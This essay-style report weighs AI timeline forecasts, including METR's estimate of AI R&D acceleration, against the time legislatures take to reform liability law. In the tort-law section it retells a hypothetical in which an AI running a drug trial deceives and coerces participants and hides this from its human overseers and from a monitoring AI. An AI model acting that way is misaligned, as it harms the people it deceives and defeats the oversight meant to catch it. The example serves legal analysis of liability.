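# AI Timelines and Whether Liability Law Can Be Reformed in Time

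## Transformative AI, timelines and the argument for early reform

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or effect on the world. Liability law determines who pays when one party's conduct injures another. Some legal scholars argue that lawmakers should start reforming liability law before AI capable of enormous damage exists. They reason that such AI may arrive within years, that changing the law also takes years, and that a rule making developers pay for harm can influence them only if they expect it while they are still deciding what to build.

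### What counts as transformative AI

The term transformative AI comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky knew this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition that a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could drive the transition itself, as a very advanced surveillance system might.

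People tend to underestimate how large a change the definition of transformative AI describes. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far more modest. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the original industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

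Forecasters often use narrower milestones than transformative AI. High-level machine intelligence, in the wording Karnofsky cites, is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. An automated coder is narrower still. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says it arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Superintelligence is the most advanced of these milestones, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a rough measure of "greatly": at virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

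Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has the least settled meaning of these terms. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten abilities, test each with adapted versions of human psychological tests, and give each a tenth of the total score. On that scale GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The score doesn't count physical skills or the ability to act autonomously. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. For the AGI forecasts it plots, AI Futures Project uses a much more demanding definition, an AI at least as good as top human experts at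 virtually all cognitive tasks.

So a system can meet one definition and fail another. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and that speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. If this AI couldn't follow a spoken conversation and forgot everything it had learned the week before, it would still be transformative, but it would not be AGI on the Hendrycks test. A machine with all the abilities of a well-educated adult could be AGI without being transformative, if it cost so much to run that hardly anyone used it.

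The definition of AGI matters for liability because a system can be dangerous long before it is general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that could come before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer pandemic pathogens or run sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids or banks. Forecasts also depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey cited by AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines beating people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

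### Why a timeline is a distribution

A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have been reached. If the median is 2035, the forecast implies a 50% chance that a law taking effect on that date will be too late.

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides a forecast of transformative AI by US presidential term, which is a useful unit for anyone thinking about legislation. He reads the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, as implying a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the term ending in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The median falls in the term from 2029 to 2033, but someone planning around the median alone would be unready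 for transformative AI arriving before that term or after January 2037.

The single most likely year in a forecast is earlier than the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that several newspapers took the title for a confident prediction, then compared the old most likely year with a newer median as if the two measured the same thing.

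Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A law that did slow development would make the actual date later without showing that the forecast was wrong. The milestones also lack precise boundaries. Ord compares them to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't name the step at which they enter it, but it is still sensible for them to rope themselves together on the way up.

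### What an injured person would have to prove

Tort law lets people who suffer harm seek compensation in court from those responsible. In the United States, judges make most of it case by case, and each state has its own version, though legislatures can change it by statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law already covers AI developers, because everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. It is unclear how courts would apply that duty to a company that builds general-purpose AI, since there is little or no case law on it.

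In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants gravely ill, and they sue.

Suppose one of them sues the developer for negligence. She has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her illness, and that harm of this sort was foreseeable. Weil's summary of his law review article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, describes the failure as extremely difficult to prove, because she must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and under current law not building the system doesn't count. If the developer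 skipped a test for deceptive behaviour that its competitors all run, she has a decent case, because courts treat departures from industry practice as strong evidence of negligence. If it ran every known test and none detected the deception, she probably loses.

She could also bring a claim under products liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for defective products. She would have to prove that the AI system is a product, that it was defective and that the defect made her ill. The claim could fail on the first requirement. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions on whether software is a product, and the most common answer appeared to be no, except where the software comes inside a physical product. States vary considerably in how much proving a defect differs from proving carelessness.

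Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took all reasonable care. She would need to prove only that its system caused her illness and that the law puts this kind of activity under the strict rule. Courts already apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify. They also warn that courts are hesitant to add new activities and typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control. That refusal would help a developer that had already sold its system to the company running the trial.

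Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter. In Weil's example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so full compensation comes to $10 million. Under existing doctrine, they would have to show malice or recklessness to get more. Internal emails might be enough evidence if they showed that engineers had watched the system lie in testing and that the company released it anyway. Weil would drop that requirement for near misses, meaning limited harms that show a far larger one could easily have happened.

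All these claims begin after somebody is hurt, whereas regulation sets rules in advance. A legislature or agency might require developers to test for deception before release, and it can fine a company that breaks the rule even if nobody is hurt. Breaking a safety rule is also powerful evidence of negligence in a lawsuit. The lawsuit still needs a victim who can trace the injury back to the developer, which is hard when an AI system has hidden what it did. But a lawsuit can succeed even if no official predicted how the system would go wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one, and want tort law to fill the gaps; Weil would make tort law the main tool.

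### The argument in four premises

Reform here means any change, by statute or court decision, that makes AI developers more clearly or more fully liable. The argument for starting early is as follows.

1. Transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving within some number of years.
2. Changing liability law takes a comparable number of years.
3. Liability reduces danger only if developers expect it when they make their decisions.
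4. Starting early costs less than being late.

Therefore, reform should begin now.

The argument depends mostly on what "comparable" means. A legal change's lead time is the time from the start of work on it to the day it applies. If the lead time is four years, what matters is the probability that transformative AI arrives within four years, which can be worrying even when the median estimate is fifteen years away. The deadline is tighter because developers need to expect liability while they are still designing a system. If a company settles a system's design a year before release, work on a law with a four-year lead time has to start five years before release, unless developers already adjust when they see the bill pass.

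Supporters of early reform must also assume that developers who expect to pay damages will build safer systems, which is not among the listed premises. Under premise 3, liability can work only if developers expect it, but that expectation could still have very little effect.

The evidence for when the technology will arrive is mostly measured trends and the record of earlier forecasts, and the trends can be less informative than they look. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, objects that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter governs whether gains in the length of task AI systems can complete speed up over time. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other methods,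 one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and one that uses AI company revenue, and the three gave quite similar dates. Continued agreement between independent methods would support the premise. It would also help to know whether the forecast milestone is the one at which serious harm becomes possible.

The pace of legal change is easier to study because statutes and lawsuits have recorded dates. Researchers could measure how long past liability reforms took from first proposal until they applied, and how long courts took to settle comparable questions. The sample should include bills that failed, since counting only successful reforms would make legislatures look faster than they are. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that it often takes several years, or even decades, to get from filing a tort claim to final judgment, and that the vast majority of viable claims settle before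 a court rules on them.

The best evidence for the premise that expected liability changes how companies behave would show firms changing their conduct after a liability rule passed and before anyone had sued under it. AI developers can already be held liable for negligence, so a study would have to isolate the effect of a clearer or stricter rule. Evidence that developers expect no near misses would count against the premise, at least for Weil's version of reform, as he concedes. So would evidence that they don't worry about damages larger than their total assets.

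The comparison of harms is the hardest part of the argument to settle with data, since one of them is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Let C be the harm from acting too early, H the harm that a timely law would prevent, and p the chance that waiting makes the law late. Starting now is worth it if p × H is greater than C. Evidence on C would come from industries where stricter liability arrived early, including which products firms abandoned, whether the public was worse off without them, and how readily legislatures repaired a bad rule. Weil expects strict liability, properly applied, to discourage only innovation whose risks exceed its expected benefits. If courts or legislatures misjudge those risks, C could be much higher.

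## When forecasters expect transformative AI

Whether a new liability rule comes too late depends first on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, meaning a system so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In May 2026, a panel of experts had given AGI a median date of 2050. The two groups disagree about the future, but they were also answering different questions, and a lot happened between May and November.

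### How forecasters arrive at a date

The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely various milestones are by various years. In its 2023 survey, the median date for machines beating people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier, and respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts published newer results in September 2026, with a median of 2042, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the progress made in 2025 and 2026.

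The same survey, by AI Impacts, asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116. The question is mostly about what machines can do, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the answer as a forecast of economic deployment as well as capability. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap between the median dates for these two milestones is hard to justify. It suggests that respondents aren't firmly committed to their dates.

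The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions). Some questions concern the next few months, so the institute can soon check who was right. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence.

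Metaculus, a public forecasting website, combines forecasts that anyone can enter and later revise. In late July 2026, its combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a handful of set tests. The forecast for the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests and also complete a physical assembly task, was October 2032.

Trend extrapolation starts from something measurable. The forecaster fits a curve, decides what level of the measure corresponds to the milestone, and reads off the date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project did this with coding uplift, the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI than without it. Their simple model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d the doubling time in months, then:

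months to arrival = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. These imply about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, with the automated coder arriving around May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays arrival by less than four months, but the estimate of today's uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that probably missed the people who find AI most useful. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives spring 2030. The doubling time is also uncertain, since it comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up.

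The final forecast also depends on judgment. The full model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60% because the model seemed overconfident to him.

AI companies publish dates as well. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, wishes it were more precise, and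 explains why it will probably prove wrong.

These companies gain when people believe their forecasts. A firm that is raising money or selling shares, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, is worth more if investors think its product will soon do the work of whole professions. Forecasting near dates probably helps them recruit too. A target like OpenAI's is also partly meant to motivate staff, so it shouldn't be read as a median forecast. But company researchers see new models months before anyone else. The AI Futures Project sensibly argues that if nobody at the companies thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would be a fairly good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some of them do expect one by then is some evidence for it.

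Here are the main estimates together.

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Unaided machines beat people at every task | Median 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Same milestone | Median 2042 | Same question as in 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 | If this happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
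| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median 2047 | If this happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear whether a government slowdown counts |
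| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Unclear whether a government slowdown counts |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
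| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | None stated |
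| OpenAI | 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |

### What the panel's 2050 implies

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panelists also forecast the year this would happen if it does. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates assume that the panel will reach agreement before 2100, the 2050 median does not mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050.

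Multiplying the answers gives an unconditional chance of AGI of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation puts the date at about 2057. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 40% by 2047.

The 40% is only approximate because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Suppose there are three experts. One gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, an 80% chance of coming by 2050. Another says 80% and 20%, and the last says 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' chances of AGI by 2050 are 76%, 16% and 20%, so the median is 20%. Multiplying the medians is more accurate if the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, which seems likely. If the same answers were paired that way, as 95%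 and 80%, 80% and 50%, and 40% and 20%, the median expert's chance would be exactly 40%.

AGI existing is also different from a panel agreeing that it exists. Experts could take years to agree, or keep arguing about a system that others had long been using. Readers criticised the Forecasting Research Institute for this style of question after an earlier round. In the comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one reader credits a blogger known as titotal with fully explaining the error and thanks the institute for revising its report.

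The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the person's cost. Falling short in a single occupation would therefore delay the date. The institute also asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of how much technologies change society, which is closer to what transformative AI means. Experts on average gave a 24% chance that AI would rank as a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank higher still, for a total of 35%. The same panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though that figure is a product of medians and isn't strictly comparable with an average. Many of these experts apparently think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's test for AGI.

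### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more, progress will speed up, and forecasts based on the past pace will give dates that are too late. Whether this will happen is probably the biggest disagreement between people who expect transformative AI in 2027 and people who expect it around 2050.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (METR, 2025). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The superforecasters gave 8%, which they raised to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers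 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the big AI companies.

Forecasters got new evidence in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true speed were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

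Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number combining scores from many tests. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

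Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (That is roughly what comes from adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the normal pace of 1.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. So they forecast again by several methods:

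- Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher.
- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Keeping only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a smaller acceleration in May.

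That these dates are close together is less reassuring than the agreement between the group's three methods in August, because most of the new estimates rely on data from one company, and METR's report influenced the authors more than any other source.

That report is difficult to check. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access.

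METR's published results leave room for a much smaller effect. Bot Mutiny notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores indicated, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In an informal poll, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest model, but METR called this very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its staff had no confidence in that conclusion and had changed their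 minds about possible obstacles several times.

The acceleration is also much clearer in data on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump in the spring. If the scores for the unreleased models are right, outside forecasters have been working from old data.

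People who accept METR's estimate still draw different conclusions from it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that others are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about extinction, most of whom think such risks are more likely a few years away.

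### What task lengths measure

METR's time horizons have influenced forecasts more than any other public measurement. METR gives AI systems tasks that people have also attempted, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve of the AI's success rate against that time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the AI succeeding half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, is always much shorter and is the better guide to how much work someone can hand over without checking it.

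These horizons have grown exponentially. In April, the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. By May, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, but said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

OpenAI's records of its own work show lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. So they failed more than half the time at tasks about as long as those Mythos Preview had completed four times out of five on METR's tests. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

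In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such figures discredit the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Benchmark tasks must be scored automatically, which favors problems tidier than real work. He adds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He is right about the current level of performance, but the growth is harder to dismiss, because success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March and success on longer tasks rose from 13%. Researchers may also be giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

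The length of task that AI can manage depends on the kind of task and the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person years to decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it forecasts hours or days for the same kind of task.

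In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that exponential growth continued for some abilities while judgment lagged behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding success, which works well when a computer can check the answer and badly when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good one. A superhuman AI researcher would need that sort of judgment, so the models' weakness at it is the best current reason to doubt that one will arrive in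 2027.

Outside software, progress looks broad and steady. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from US occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030. Success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, which is far below the top-decile professional standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

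### The case for a slower pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because it requires new habits, new workflows and often new laws. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around the motors. In hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill, the need for safety slows adoption further. On this view, a laboratory could have a very capable system years before the economy looked any different. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on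 METR's open-ended tasks.

I think the weak point in this argument is where adoption has to happen.

Only a few companies have to adopt AI for AI research to speed itself up, and they are adopting it very fast. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Dangerous uses don't depend on wide adoption either, since a cyberattack needs only one attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is much stronger as a prediction about jobs, medicine and economic growth, where the slow steps happen outside the AI companies.

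Other sceptics doubt that large language models are the right technology. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said again in September 2026 that they won't lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works, and that researchers need a different design. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long held that these models are unreliable when a problem differs from their training data, and in September he disputed claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Even if either of them is right about language models, transformative AI could arrive earlier than he expects if those models help researchers find a better design.

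Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Asked about the bottlenecks, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). An impressive demonstration can come years before a reliable product. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected. Karpathy made his estimate before the advances of 2026, but even that estimate puts AGI around 2035, well before the Forecasting Research Institute panel's medians.

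### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

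Forecasters appear to have underestimated AI progress again in 2026. In April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's 80% horizon would be by the end of the year, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The institute has since concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the panel's 2050 forecast earlier, but how much earlier is unclear, because scores on tidy tests have run ahead of performance at real work.

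The AI Futures Project has overestimated some developments and underestimated others. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) described events in enough detail for others to grade, which few forecasts do. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI was giving software research only 17% of the boost the scenario had predicted by then. AI company revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it.

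By August the AI Futures Project had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also admitted that the scenario had been wrong on some points. The public had paid less attention to AI than predicted, and China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

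Their dates have moved just as much. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. Metaculus medians have also moved both earlier and later over the years. A forecaster whose median can shift by three years in three months probably started with too narrow a distribution. The November dates could move back just as quickly if METR's estimate turns out to be too high.

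## How long legislatures take to change liability law

The European Union's new product liability law applies more than four years after it was proposed, while California enacted an AI safety law in under nine months. Much of the difference comes from what the laws do. Legislatures have been fairly quick to make AI companies publish information and much slower to make them pay for harm.

### Where the time goes

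A new liability law goes through five stages. First, somebody puts the problem on the agenda by convincing officials that the existing law is inadequate. Officials or legislators then draft a text, and the legislature debates, amends and passes it. Many laws then give companies time to prepare before the new rules apply. In the fifth stage, a victim or an official brings the first enforcement case, and a court has to decide what the law means. Lead time excludes this last stage, which can add years of uncertainty.

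The EU's revised Product Liability Directive took about eight and a half years, and half of that time passed before the proposal was published. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a review of the old directive in May 2018 and a proposal for a new one in September 2022, so the agenda and drafting stages took over four years. The European Parliament and the member states took another 25 months to agree on the text and adopt it. Governments and companies then got almost 26 months to prepare.

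The table counts from the proposal anyway, because the start of the agenda stage is rarely clear.

| Measure | What it does about liability | Proposed | Enacted | Applies | Proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (US) | Caps payouts for nuclear accidents | 1956 | September 1957 | On enactment | Over a year |
| First Product Liability Directive (EU) | Strict liability for defective products | September 1976 | July 1985 | July 1988 | Nearly 12 years |
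| Superfund law (US) | Makes polluters pay to clean up waste sites | June 1979 | December 1980 | On enactment | 18 months |
| Oil Pollution Act (US) | Strict liability for oil spills, up to a cap | March 1989 | August 1990 | On enactment, for later spills | 17 months |
| AI Act (EU) | No right to compensation; fines | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 to August 2028 | 45 to 87 months |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Extends the 1985 rules to software | September 2022 | October 2024 | 9 December 2026 | 50 months |
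| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Would have made fault easier to prove | September 2022 | Never | Never | None |
| SB 1047 (California) | Duty of care, with lawsuits by the attorney general | February 2024 | Never (veto) | Never | None |
| AI Act (Colorado) | Duty of care against discrimination | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never | None |
| SB 53 (California) | No new liability for harm; disclosure | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
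| RAISE Act (New York) | No new liability for harm; disclosure | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Would let victims sue AI companies | September 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | Over 14 months so far |

The table lists well-known laws and bills, so it makes legislatures look more productive than they are. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposes many state AI laws. State legislators had introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and 131 of them (about 12%) had become law when the association published its count that November.

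### Two European proposals from the same day

The EU left two years between adopting the revised Product Liability Directive and applying it, partly because each member state must write a directive into its national law. The new rules cover only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts will still decide many claims under the old rules for some years.

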